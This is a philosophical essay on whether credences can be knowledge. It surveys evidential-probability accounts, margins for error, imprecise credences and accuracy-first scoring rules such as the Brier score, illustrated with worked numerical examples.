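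Williamson gave an influential definition of evidential probability in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). You start with a prior, a probability measure that reflects how plausible each hypothesis is before any investigation. You then condition it on everything you know, which means setting aside the possibilities your knowledge rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so they add up to 1. If someone has rolled a fair die, the prior probability of a six is 1/6. If you learn only that the number is even, your evidential probability for a six becomes 1/3.

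We could then say that a credence is knowledge when it matches the evidential probability and you hold it because your evidence supports it. The second condition seems natural because the match could otherwise be a coincidence. You might have a credence of 1/3 in a six just because 1/3 is your favourite fraction.

This addition does not help with Moss's Gettier cases. The biologist has her 0.8 credence because her evidence supports it, but it still isn't knowledge, since she was lucky to ask an honest assistant.

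There might also be no correct prior for her credence to match. Lennertz asks how likely it is, on our evidence, that it rained in Rome on a particular day about two thousand years ago, and how likely it would be on no evidence. He is moderately optimistic that such questions have answers. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that you can doubt that evidential probabilities always exist, or are always precise, and still accept that they sometimes do. Their coin example supports this more modest claim, but it doesn't help much with cases that lack its symmetry, which include most forecasts that people care about. Moss doesn't need a correct prior. Easwaran stresses that the measures in her contents do not represent chances or evidential probabilities.

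On a more demanding version of the account, you know a probability when you know that your evidence supports it. The biologist meets this condition too, since she can know how strongly her specimens support a prediction about the next fly.

Suppose a health official reads in a laboratory report that most of the water samples from a town contained cholera. She knows that an outbreak is highly probable on her evidence. But the laboratory mixed up its labels, and the samples came from somewhere else. You know about the mix-up and think that an outbreak is very unlikely. You can say that she knows what her evidence supports, but you can't say that she knows an outbreak is likely, because you don't think it is.

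The demanding version also rules out too much knowledge. A child who sees dark clouds can apparently know that it will probably rain without having considered how strongly clouds indicate rain.

### Credences as beliefs about probability

Moon and Jackson propose that credences and beliefs about evidence, treated so far as separate states, are the same state. On this proposal, being 0.6 confident of rain is believing that rain is 0.6 likely, where "likely" means roughly that your evidence supports it. Only Moon accepts the proposal. Jackson holds that belief and credence are distinct attitudes, but she thinks philosophers have dismissed the proposal too quickly. If it is right, a credence can be knowledge in the same way other beliefs can, because it is a belief about probability.

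Buchanan and Dogramaci support the identification with an argument from assertion. Someone who says that rain is very likely does not assert anything more strongly than someone who says that rain is unlikely, so the degree of probability must be part of what each asserts. We can believe what other people assert, so the degree must also be part of what we believe. This is a good argument that the contents of beliefs include probabilities. But Moss also accepts this, so the argument does not show that the probabilities are evidential.

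*Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities* (Lennertz 2023) explains a proof by Mark Schroeder that limits what these contents could be. Suppose there were one proposition, *q*, such that any rational person is 0.4 confident of rain exactly when she believes *q*. If *q* could be true when it rains, someone could be certain of both *q* and rain, and so believe *q* without being 0.4 confident of rain. If *q* could be true when it doesn't rain, someone could be certain of *q* and have no confidence in rain. So *q* would have to be false whether or not it rains, and no rational person would believe it.

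Lennertz accepts the proof and concludes that different people with the same credence believe different propositions. Your 0.4 credence in rain is a belief about your current evidence, and mine is a belief about mine. He compares this to thinking "I am sitting on the couch now" twice, ten minutes apart. You would describe both thoughts in the same words, but they are about different times.

This makes it harder to explain disagreement. Suppose you say that it is 87 percent likely to rain in central Lagos on 30 July 2049, and someone else says that it isn't. If you are each talking about your own evidence, you could both be right. Lennertz mentions several possible explanations. For example, people in a conversation may presuppose that they share the relevant evidence, or they may be talking about the evidence they will have by the time they need to act. These explanations seem plausible for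 two colleagues planning a trip, but less so for the spies in London who overhear the criminals in Paris, since the spies know that they have different evidence from the criminals and share no plans with them.

The biologist case is also a problem for this version. Moon and Jackson say that if beliefs can be right by luck, credences can be too. But if her credence is just a belief about how strongly *her* evidence supports long wings, she isn't right by luck. If she had asked a disgruntled assistant, she would have had different evidence, and she could have been equally right about what that evidence supported.

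### Whose evidence?

Buchanan and Dogramaci avoid these difficulties by making the truth of a probability belief relative to an assessor's evidence, much as MacFarlane does for the contents in his own theory. On their view, a probability belief is true or false relative to both a possible world, which they take to fix the correct prior, and a body of evidence. "It is 1/3 likely that the die came up six" is true relative to the evidence that it came up even, and false relative to the evidence that it came up odd. They say you should assess everyone's probability beliefs, including your own past ones, by your present evidence.

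The spies and the criminals then disagree in the ordinary sense, because no single body of evidence makes both their claims true. Schroeder's proof does not apply either, since it assumes that the truth of what you believe depends only on which world is actual.

This version also seems to explain what is wrong with the biologist's credence, though Buchanan and Dogramaci do not discuss her. We know that 80 percent of the colony have long wings, so her credence of 0.8 is true by our evidence. But a disgruntled assistant could easily have led her to a credence of 0.3, which would have been false by the same evidence, so her credence is unsafe.

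The view is now close to Moss's, but Buchanan and Dogramaci object that she can offer only a deflationary account of truth. They think a set of probability spaces has no truth conditions of its own, just as the number 5 would have none if we used numbers to represent beliefs. Their pairs of worlds and evidence give a more informative account of truth, provided there is a correct prior.

Moss uses an example to argue against all evidential accounts. Two demigods have the same evidence, believe exactly the same propositions, and agree about which credences the evidence supports. But one is more confident of rain than the other, so Moss concludes that they disagree about something that is not a proposition. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that this depends on what counts as a proposition. If the relative contents in their account don't count, Buchanan and Dogramaci can describe the disagreement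 just as Moss does. If those contents do count, one demigod believes a proposition that the other doesn't, namely that rain is likely, and the example is impossible as described.

That seems a fair answer to the claim that the demigods believe the same propositions. But it leaves us with a demigod whose credence differs from the one she says her evidence supports. Buchanan and Dogramaci have to explain how she can be in that state if credences are beliefs about evidential probability.

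### When the evidence is conclusive but unreadable

A similar problem arises when people are unsure what their evidence supports. Later in Konek's story, Amy learns from a mathematician that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Lennertz specifies the claim, which is that the enormous prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. Amy knows that large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out how this one ends. It seems reasonable for her to be 0.5 confident that the package arrived.

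But Amy also knows that her evidence settles whether the package will arrive. The size of the number determines its last digit, so her evidence supports the package's arrival to degree 1 or 0. She doesn't believe the degree is 0.5, so her credence can't be a belief about what her evidence supports. Philosophers call this the inscrutable evidence argument.

(She could have worked it out fairly easily. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 is one more than a multiple of four. That power of 2 therefore ends in 2, the prime ends in 1, and the package arrived.)

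Moon and Jackson consider a similar case in which a trustworthy genie tells Sally that her complicated evidence either strongly supports a claim or strongly opposes it, but not which. They answer that Sally's total evidence includes what the genie said and the fact that she can't interpret the rest. That total might support the claim to degree 0.5. Buchanan and Dogramaci say the same about a meteorologist who knows that a drug has affected her ability to read her data.

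The evidential account works for the meteorologist, because her data do not logically guarantee rain, but it is harder to apply to Amy. A probability measure gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, and conditioning on further evidence cannot lower it. So a prior of the usual kind will give the package a probability of 1, however much evidence we add about Amy's difficulty with large numbers. To get 0.5, the account needs priors that allow for the limits of ordinary thinkers, and these would not be probability measures in the usual sense.

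Moss seems to have the same problem with this version of the case. Her contents are also made of probability measures, and if those measures range only over genuine possibilities, none of them gives a mathematical truth a probability of 0.5. The case is therefore stronger evidence that credences about mathematics are hard for everyone to account for than that Moss's account is better. Sally's case is a fairer test of the two accounts, but the reply from total evidence has some force there.

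Lennertz replies differently, using the idea of acceptance. You accept a claim when you take it for granted for some purpose, whether or not you believe it. You might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, though you know they are not exactly true. In another of his examples, Zelda calculates a restaurant tip by a complicated method and keeps getting either $45 or $55. Her parking is about to run out, so she accepts $50 and asks each of the five diners for $10. She knows $50 is the wrong answer by her own method, but it is sensible to act on. Lennertz says that Amy similarly accepts that her package is 50 percent likely to have arrived. This explains why she would take an even bet on it or ask a neighbour to check her porch.

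We could then count Amy's acceptance as a credence, in which case credences are still thoughts about evidential probability but not always beliefs. Or we could say that she has no 0.5 credence and only acts as if she had one. Lennertz leans towards the second option, partly because accepting inconsistent claims is not obviously irrational. Amy could accept both that the package is 45 percent likely to have arrived and that it is 55 percent likely, and either figure might justify calling the neighbour. If credences could be acceptances, it would be harder to explain why they should be coherent.

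On both options, Lennertz denies that Amy knows her package is 50 percent likely to have arrived, because she knows that the evidential probability is 0 or 1. If he is right, her case isn't a counterexample to the view that probabilistic knowledge is knowledge of evidential probability.

But acceptance doesn't seem to describe Amy well. Michael Bratman, whose account of acceptance Lennertz follows, says that what we accept can be under our direct voluntary control. Zelda could have chosen $55 to be generous, but Amy doesn't seem able to choose how confident she is. She finds herself no more inclined to think that the package arrived than that it didn't, much as she would with a covered coin. If that isn't a credence, we need to know how the coin case feels different to her.

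### Can you disagree with your own evidence?

Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* (2026), presses the problem from the demigod case. He imagines someone who accepts bets on a claim and says she is confident of it, but also judges it improbable on her evidence and on any other relevant evidence. He says we can understand her, which we couldn't if having a high credence simply meant believing that the evidential probability is high. Schwarz has argued elsewhere that such a person can even be rational, but his argument here doesn't require that.

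He adds that Bayesians have never treated this link as part of what the word "credence" means. Rudolf Carnap thought that your credences should ideally match the support your evidence provides, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti disagreed, but both sides took the question to be how credences ought to relate to evidence.

The objection works well against Moon and Jackson. On their view, the agent believes both that the claim is probable on her evidence and that it is improbable on her evidence, which is a contradiction. Buchanan and Dogramaci can answer the objection more easily because they distinguish the belief that rain is likely from the belief that rain is likely *on your evidence*. The first guides what you do, while the second is a judgment about which credence would be rational. Someone might hold the first without the second, as a person might keep smoking while judging that she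 should stop.

That lets us understand Schwarz's agent, but only as someone making a mistake. By Buchanan and Dogramaci's rule, she should judge her belief by her present evidence and call it false. An agent who has thought the matter through and stands by her credence would reject the rule, and it seems too strong to say that she has misunderstood what it is to be confident of something.

Schwarz suggests repairing the account by dropping evidence from it, so that "rain is 0.4 likely" is true relative to any probability measure that gives rain 0.4, whether or not that measure comes from a prior and a body of evidence. The agent's confidence then no longer conflicts with her judgment about the evidence. But the new content is true relative to exactly the measures that Moss includes in hers. Schwarz also doubts that we can explain what it is to believe this content without mentioning credence,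 since the belief doesn't represent the world as being one way or another. That would be a problem for anyone who hoped to reduce credence to ordinary belief. Moss can accept it, because on her account believing that rain is 0.4 likely is the same as being 0.4 confident of rain.

Schwarz also objects that these views leave other beliefs with no role in determining what you should do. In standard decision theory, your credences and desires settle that. If credences are beliefs about probability, then your belief that the shop is shut apparently plays no part unless it is also a belief about probability. Moss can answer this more easily, since she treats the belief that the shop is shut as having a probabilistic content too, namely that the shop is shut with probability 1.

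The evidential accounts still need to explain what makes one prior correct, and how a sane person can knowingly keep a credence that her evidence doesn't support. Moss doesn't have to explain either, but she faces a different problem. If two people see the same five heads but started with different priors, their exact credences can't both be knowledge. If there is a correct prior, Buchanan and Dogramaci can say that at most one of the two has the right number. If there isn't, Moss has to say what could make one person's credence knowledge and not the other's, or admit that neither knows anything so exact.

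## How precise can a known probability be?

If two people see the same five coin tosses land heads, and one ends up 0.82 confident of heads on the next toss and the other 0.78, they can't both know the exact probability of heads. But both may know that it is between 0.75 and 0.85. MacFarlane also uses a range in his first example of what we can know on Moss's view, that it is between 50 and 90 percent likely to snow tomorrow.

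You can believe a range like this even if your own confidence is precise. If you are exactly 0.7 confident of snow, you believe both that snow is exactly 0.7 likely and that it is between 0.5 and 0.9 likely, but you may know only the second.

### Judging a tree by eye

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson argued that inexact methods leave a margin for error around what we know. In his example, Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can see that it isn't 60 or 6,000 inches tall, but he can't see that it isn't 665, since a tree of that height would look the same to him. If he believed that it wasn't 665 inches tall, he would be right only by luck. He can know that the tree isn't a given height only if that height is far enough from the true one.

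Williamson concludes that you can know something without knowing that you know it. Suppose Magoo always knew what he knew. He knows that the tree isn't 60 inches tall, so he would know that he knows this. Because he knows how limited his eyesight is, he also knows that if the tree were 61 inches tall, he would not know that it wasn't 60. He could therefore work out that it isn't 61 inches tall. The same reasoning would then rule out 62, and after 606 steps he would "know" that the tree isn't 666 inches tall, though that is its actual height.

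Suppose you estimate probabilities by a method that could easily be off by 5 percentage points. You report 20 percent, and that happens to be correct. You could easily have reported 20 percent if the correct figure had been 16 or 24, so you don't know that the probability is exactly 20 percent. At most, you know that it is between 15 and 25 percent.

You know that you know a range only if you would still know it under every figure that, for all you know, might be correct. The correct figure might be 25 percent, in which case you could know only that it was between 20 and 30, or it might be 15 percent, in which case you could know only that it was between 10 and 20. So the narrowest range you can know that you know is 10 to 30 percent.

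Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that Williamson's reasoning is fallacious. On his view, a margin for error limits what someone learns from an inexact look, not everything she knows. This matters for forecasters because they have more to go on than an impression of how likely something is. If a forecaster has good independent grounds for thinking that her method is never off by more than 5 percentage points, she can know by inference from its estimate of 20 percent that the probability is between 15 and 25 percent. She may well also know that she knows this. The wider range seems right for people who only know from experience that their estimates are fairly good.

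Even if Williamson is right, uncertainty about whether you know something doesn't show that you don't. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) describes a model with three possibilities in a row, which we can think of as a tree being short, medium or tall. All three are equally probable before you look, and you can never rule out the actual one or its neighbours. If the tree is short, you know that it isn't tall. But you can't rule out that it is medium, and if it were, you wouldn't know that it wasn't tall. The probability on your evidence that you know it isn't tall is therefore only 1/2. Adding more possibilities can bring this probability as close to 0 as you like.

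### Is there a correct figure to miss?

The argument about trees carries over to probabilities only if there is a correct probability that an estimate can miss. Williamson's model shows how a correct probability could exist even if you can't find it by reflection. When the tree is short, the evidential probability that it is short is 1/2. If it were medium, you couldn't rule out any of the possible heights, and that probability would be only 1/3. So when the tree is short, the evidential probability is exactly 1/2, but for all you know it is 1/3, since the tree might be medium.

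Moss rejects the assumption in this form, since she doesn't think a credence has to match a chance, a frequency or an evidential probability. Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti would also deny that evidence always determines a correct credence.

But Moss can accept a version of the argument, because she requires probabilistic knowledge to be safe. If you are 0.2 confident of rain but could easily have been 0.25 confident when rain was still 0.2 likely, your exact credence looks unsafe, though your belief that rain is between 0.15 and 0.25 likely can still be safe.

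Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's argument fails when the quantity you are estimating has the same value in all the close cases. A tree could easily have been an inch taller, but if evidence supports hypotheses to fixed degrees, the degree to which this evidence supports rain could not easily have been different. If that degree is 0.2, the belief that it is exactly 0.2 would be true in every close case, however you arrived at it.

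That seems to rule out only the simplest form of the argument. A forecaster who settles on 20 percent but would have said 25 in a better mood is like someone who correctly guesses that 17 times 13 is 221. Her knowledge is limited by how easily she could have given a different answer, even if the correct answer could not easily have been different.

### Two ways to be 0.5 confident

Suppose a historian writes down a claim about medieval Mongolian law and seals it in an envelope. She knows whether the claim is true. You don't know what it says, or whether she tried to choose a true one. If you had to give a probability that it is true, you might say 0.5, which is also your credence that a fair coin will land heads. Yet you seem to know that the coin is 0.5 likely to land heads, but not that the claim is 0.5 likely to be true.

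A margin for error can explain why only the 0.5 for the coin seems to be known, or at least known to be very nearly right. You don't know the coin's exact chance of landing heads, since even 10,000 tosses would not reliably distinguish a chance of 0.5 from one of 0.501. You can still be exactly 0.5 confident of heads if you have no more reason to suspect a slight bias towards heads than an equal bias towards tails, because the possible biases then average out. If you are wrong to treat the two directions alike, the right credence will still be very close to 0.5, whereas with the envelope it could be almost anything.

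Under the principle of indifference, you should be equally confident of two claims when you have no more reason to believe one than the other. It gives 0.5 in both cases. The usual objection is that its answers, like those of maximum entropy, depend on how you describe the problem. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides of up to 2 feet, and you know nothing else about them. You have no more reason to expect the next tile to have a side of up to 1 foot than a longer one, so the principle gives each a probability of 0.5. But the tiles with sides of up to 1 foot are also the tiles with areas of up to 1 square foot, and the area could be anything up to 4 square feet. If you divide that range into four equal bands, the principle gives the same tiles a probability of only 0.25.

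The philosopher Roger White defended the principle of indifference in 2010, arguing that the mistake is in the judgments about reasons. If you have as much reason to expect an area between 0 and 1 as one between 1 and 2, and as much reason to expect a short side as a long one, it seems to follow that you have as much reason to expect an area between 1 and 2 as one between 1 and 4. That is absurd, because the larger range contains the smaller one and more. So at least one of the judgments was wrong, whether or not we accept the principle.

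*Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails. Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't tell us which judgment to give up, so we still don't know how likely the next tile is to have a short side.

Another of White's arguments applies directly to the envelope. The historian paints over a fair coin, then writes whichever of "true" and "false" is correct on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. She tosses it, and "true" comes up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so you should be equally confident of both. Seeing the word doesn't seem to tell you anything about whether the coin landed heads. Your credence in heads should therefore stay at 0.5, and your credence in the claim should be 0.5 too.

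Someone who thinks that no single number suits the envelope will disagree. Suppose her opinion about the claim includes every value from 0.1 to 0.9. On a measure that gives the claim 0.9, the probability that "true" comes up is 0.45 + 0.05, or 0.5. The coin lands heads in 0.45 of that 0.5, so once she sees "true", the measure gives heads 0.9. A measure that started with 0.1 for the claim gives heads 0.1. Her credence in heads has gone from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9, a change philosophers call dilation, and the same would have happened if "false" had come up.

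The word on the coin is evidence for heads if the claim is likely to be true and against heads if it is likely to be false, but you can't tell which. So looking at the coin could destroy your knowledge that heads is 0.5 likely, which is strange, especially when you could predict the loss. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that many other theories of rational opinion allow similar losses, so dilation isn't a special problem for people who use ranges.

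### Opinions without a single number

The woman who uses a range for the envelope has an imprecise credence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, motivates such credences in the usual way, by noting that our evidence often isn't rich enough to justify an exact number. Her opinion should then include every probability measure compatible with her evidence.

Easwaran reports that Moss suggests in her book that imprecise credences might be better than precise ones. They fit Moss's account of belief well, since a person with an imprecise credence believes a content if every measure in that credence belongs to the content. If her range for the envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.9, she believes that the claim is between 0.1 and 0.9 likely, but she doesn't believe that it is 0.5 likely, and so she doesn't know that it is.

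Carr (2019) argues that precise credences can explain as much as imprecise ones if we add uncertainty about what to believe. On this view, you can be exactly 0.5 confident of the claim in the envelope while being very unsure that 0.5 is the right credence to have. This explains equally well why you don't know that the claim is 0.5 likely, and it fits people who would say "fifty-fifty" if you asked them. But it assumes that there is a right credence, so it will appeal less to anyone who doubts that evidence determines one.

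A standard objection to imprecise credences is that they can make learning impossible, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, so you include every prior equivalent to having already seen some number of imaginary tosses. You then see 80 heads in 100 real tosses. A prior with a million imaginary tails still puts the probability of heads close to 0, and one with a million imaginary heads puts it close to 1. The real tosses have not narrowed your range at all, and however many more you see, some of your priors will contain enough imaginary tosses to outweigh them.

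Moss replies in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (2020) that rationality can place requirements on the whole set of measures, not only on each measure separately. This is a promising way to deal with the coin. Each stubborn prior would eventually shift if you tossed the coin enough times, but the range of the whole set would never narrow. Requiring that some number of tosses would narrow the range rules out that set without faulting any single prior in it.

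For example, you could include only priors equivalent to two imaginary tosses, divided between heads and tails in any proportion. Before any real tosses, your range for heads would still run from 0 to 1. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, it would run from 8/12 to 10/12, or about 0.67 to 0.83. After 80 heads in 100, it would run from about 0.78 to 0.80. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that belief inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

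Nothing in your evidence seems to favour a limit of two imaginary tosses over a limit of four, yet with four the last range would start at about 0.77. If imprecise credences are meant to avoid precision that the evidence doesn't justify, it is awkward that the ends of the range are so precise. This problem affects knowledge less than rational credence, because you can know that heads is between 0.7 and 0.9 likely without knowing the narrowest range that your evidence supports.

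### Why "close enough" is not enough

An example from Moss shows why we can't define knowing a probability as having a credence close enough to the right one. Under that definition, you could know that it is probably snowing, and that if it is probably snowing, it is not July, yet fail to know that it is not July.

Suppose you have lost track of the date in a cold place where the chance of snow in July is never more than 0.49. It is July, and the chance of snow is 0.49, but you are 0.51 confident that it is snowing. Your confidence is off by only 0.02, so on the proposal you would know that it is probably snowing. You also know that if it is probably snowing, it is not July. You validly infer that it is not July, but this is false, so you can't know it, even though you supposedly knew both premises.

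We normally expect to extend our knowledge by inference. Inference can fail to do this under the "close enough" proposal, because a tiny error about snow can lead to a complete error about the month. The proposal also violates factivity, since you would know that it is probably snowing when snow isn't probable.

The better solution is to make the tolerance part of what you know. If you know only that the probability of snow is between 0.45 and 0.55, you are right, and you can't infer anything from that about whether it is July.

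Words like "roughly" do this in ordinary speech. Moss, in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, develops the idea that we often speak loosely about what people believe, and Easwaran explains how the idea applies to words about precision. A speaker who says "exactly" asks the listener to be stricter than usual about how close the claim must be to the truth, whereas "approximately" changes the content of the claim. So if the right figure is 22 percent, "20 percent likely" is strictly false, though it may pass as loose speech, while "roughly 20 percent likely" can be strictly true.

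Someone who says that AI catastrophe is roughly 20 percent likely is therefore committed to a range, even if she hasn't decided exactly where it ends. She has to reject 2 percent and 60 percent, but not 18 percent or 22 percent. She doesn't have to think that every figure in the range is equally well supported, and her own credence could be exactly 22 percent.

If she should assert only what she knows, her margin for error also has to fit inside the range. Suppose "roughly 20 percent" means 15 to 25 percent in her conversation. A method that could easily be off by 5 points may just support the remark, but one that could easily be off by 15 doesn't, even if 20 happens to be right. On Williamson's view, the first method still wouldn't support the further claim that she *knows* catastrophe is roughly 20 percent likely, because the range would have to run from 10 to 30. Small probabilities require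 a more precise method. "Roughly 1 percent" would normally exclude 6 percent, so a method that could easily be off by 5 points can't support it.

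## Should credences aim at accuracy or at knowledge?

A forecaster whose method could easily be off by 15 points doesn't know that rain is roughly 20 percent likely. But her 0.2 credence may still turn out to be close to the truth, and according to accuracy-first epistemology, nothing else fundamentally matters about a credence. On this view, the ideal credence in a claim is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a credence is better the closer it is to that ideal. Accuracy-first philosophers try to derive every other norm for credences, including coherence and fit with the evidence, from this one goal. James Joyce gave an influential argument from accuracy in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew developed the approach in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016).

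### Scoring a credence

Comparing the accuracy of credences requires a scoring rule, a formula for how far a credence lies from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes one of the most popular, the Brier score, which squares that distance. If you are 0.2 confident of rain and it stays dry, the penalty is 0.2², or 0.04. If it rains, the penalty is 0.8², or 0.64. To score several credences together, you add up their penalties.

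The Brier score rewards sincerity. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.2 and you have to report a number *r*, which we will then score. The cost you should expect is

0.2(1 − *r*)² + 0.8*r*² = 0.16 + (*r* − 0.2)².

Suppose your credence is 0.2 and your report is scored by its squared error. If you report 0.2, your expected penalty is 0.16. If you report 0.5, it is 0.25. Any report other than your real credence adds the square of the difference to the expected penalty. Philosophers call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting your real credence always gives you a lower expected penalty than any other report.

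Unsquared distance is not strictly proper. If your credence in rain were 0.2, you would expect a penalty of 0.32 from reporting 0.2 but only 0.2 from reporting 0, so you would do better to pretend you were certain of a dry day.

Joyce argues that a good measure of accuracy must be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. He thinks that for any coherent credences, some evidence would make them the only rational ones to have, such as the information that they match the chances. But if someone with those credences expected others to be at least as accurate, she could rationally switch. Alan Hájek objects that some coherent credences may not match any possible chances, because people also have credences about what the chances are, and it isn't obvious that claims about chances have chances.

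Another way to justify a scoring rule is to look at the decisions that credences lead to, as Ben Levinstein does, building on work by Mark Schervish. Suppose someone will offer you a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price that is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1. With a credence of 0.2, you will buy the ticket if the price is below 20p. Compared with someone who knows whether it will rain, you will lose an average of 32p if it rains, because you will turn down tickets worth buying, and an average of 2p if it stays dry. In pounds, these losses are half the Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.04.

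### Why incoherent credences do worse

Suppose you have a credence of 0.3 in a claim and 0.3 in its negation. One of the two is true, so one credence is off by 0.7 and the other by 0.3. The squared errors add up to 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58, whichever is true. With a credence of 0.5 in each, they would add up to 0.50 either way. The second pair of credences dominates the first, which means it is more accurate whether the claim is true or false.

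The same is true of incoherent credences in general. For any continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. Accuracy-first philosophers conclude that incoherence is irrational. Their argument, unlike the Dutch book argument, doesn't rely on the assumption that you will bet on anything.

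It does assume something about how to measure accuracy. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and you have a credence of 1/3 in each. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up each credence's distance from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), your total is 4/3, while someone with a credence of 0 in all three scores 1. Her credences are incoherent, but by this measure they are more accurate than yours whichever claim is true. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, argue that only quadratic measures such as the Brier score avoid certain dilemmas for people who try to minimise inaccuracy. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* objects that one of their conditions already assumes straight-line (Euclidean) distance, without giving a reason to prefer it.

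### From accuracy to evidence

Your credences can be coherent without fitting your evidence. Suppose you know that a bent coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads on the next toss. The table gives the inaccuracy of three pairs of credences under each result, and the average inaccuracy weighted by the chances of the two results.

| Credences in heads and tails | Cost if heads | Cost if tails | Average cost |
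|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Neither of the last two pairs dominates the other. Lewis's principle requires you to prefer 0.3 and 0.7, and accuracy-first philosophers explain why by adding the rule that you should minimise average inaccuracy when you know the chances. Pettigrew supports the principle of indifference with a different rule, that you should minimise the worst possible inaccuracy when you have no evidence. For a claim and its negation, this means a credence of 0.5 in each.

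Christopher Meacham worries that such rules may be incompatible, and that some of them concern more than the pursuit of truth. The table illustrates the first worry. For the bent coin, the worst-case rule would favour 0.5 and 0.5, whose inaccuracy is never above 0.50, over 0.3 and 0.7, whose inaccuracy could be 0.98. An accuracy-first philosopher can restrict the worst-case rule to people without evidence, but must then explain why someone who cares only about accuracy should be cautious before learning the chances and not afterwards.

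### Two biologists with the same score

The biologist who happened to ask an honest assistant is 0.8 confident that the next fly will have long wings. Suppose a colleague studies the same colony in another laboratory, where all the assistants are honest, and has the same credence. Both credences will receive a penalty of 0.04 if the fly has long wings and 0.64 if it doesn't, and both scientists expect a penalty of 0.16. Yet the colleague seems to know how likely long wings are, while the biologist is right only by luck. Since their credences are scored identically, the scores can't show what the biologist lacks.

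The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who thinks accuracy is the only fundamental merit must either derive any other supposed merit from accuracy or deny that it is a merit.

The first option is to blame the biologist's method. Konek notes that we can assess credences by the reliability of what produced them, just as we assess full beliefs. Suppose only one of the biologist's ten assistants is honest, and specimens from any of the others would have given her a credence of 0.3. Since 80 percent of the colony have long wings, a credence of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16, and a credence of 0.3 has one of 0.41. If she picks an assistant at random, her average squared error is 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.41, or 0.385. Her colleague's is 0.16. So the biologist's method is much less accurate, even though it worked this time.

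This reply depends on how we describe her method. If her method was to ask that particular assistant, its average inaccuracy is 0.16 too. A good average also doesn't guarantee knowledge. The forecaster whose secret benefactor pays voters to make her predictions come true has a very accurate method, but her accuracy doesn't come from skill, which Konek thinks knowledge requires.

It is also unclear why a bad method should make an accurate credence any worse. If a clerk adds up a bill correctly, his carelessness doesn't make the total any less correct. If accuracy is the only fundamental merit, and a good method matters only because it tends to produce accurate credences, then a better method would not have improved the biologist's credence, which is already accurate. For full beliefs, epistemologists call this the swamping problem.

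So an accuracy-first philosopher may do better to take the second option and say that nothing is wrong with the biologist's credence. She was lucky to get it, but a genuine banknote picked by luck from a pile of forgeries is still as good as any other. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it should probably also say that nothing is wrong with Smith's lucky belief about the Ford and Barcelona, since the belief is true. Most epistemologists would find that hard to accept, and the biologist's credence seems defective in the same way.

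### What would knowledge add?

We can also turn the challenge around and ask what knowledge adds. The colleague's credence is coherent, fits her evidence and has the lowest inaccuracy she could expect. Calling it knowledge too doesn't make it more accurate or give anyone better advice. The biologist can't tell that she isn't in her colleague's position, so if we told her to have only credences that are knowledge, she would keep the one she has.

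A defender of knowledge might answer that the biologist should have checked her assistants, but an accuracy-first philosopher can explain this too. In the version of the case where she is 0.95 confident that her sample is fair, she is 0.785 confident of long wings and should expect that credence to have an inaccuracy of about 0.169. If she first found out whether the sample was fair, her credence would become either 0.8 or 0.5, and her expected inaccuracy would fall to 0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.165. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it is easy enough.

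The expected saving is tiny because she trusts her assistants. If she were certain of their honesty, she would expect to save nothing by checking, though she would be in just as much danger of being misled. Whether she has knowledge depends on that danger, not on how much of it she suspects. This seems to be an advantage of assessing her credence by whether it is knowledge, at least if we want to know how good her position is and not just whether she is reasonable.

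### Does accuracy already depend on knowledge?

Another possible answer is that we need knowledge to say what the pursuit of accuracy requires. When we compared the inaccuracy of credences in a claim and its negation, we considered both the possibility that the claim was true and the possibility that it was false. But if you already know that it is raining, it seems pointless to consider how accurate your credence would be on a dry day. If we exclude dry days, a credence of 1 in rain is perfectly accurate in every remaining possibility, so it dominates any lower credence. Anyone making an accuracy argument therefore needs to specify which possible worlds count.

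In *Credal accuracy and knowledge*, Robert Weston Siscoe considers which worlds should count when we assess a credence's accuracy. If all and only the genuinely possible worlds counted, you would have to be certain of every necessary truth. But a philosophy student might have no reason to prefer one of two theories of causation, even though one is necessarily true and the other is impossible. It would be irrational for her to be certain of the true theory, even though that credence would be the most accurate at every genuinely possible world.

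Leitgeb and Pettigrew instead count exactly the worlds that are epistemically possible for the person. On a standard account, these are the worlds compatible with what she knows. The student doesn't know which theory is true, so both remain possible for her and she can be equally confident in each.

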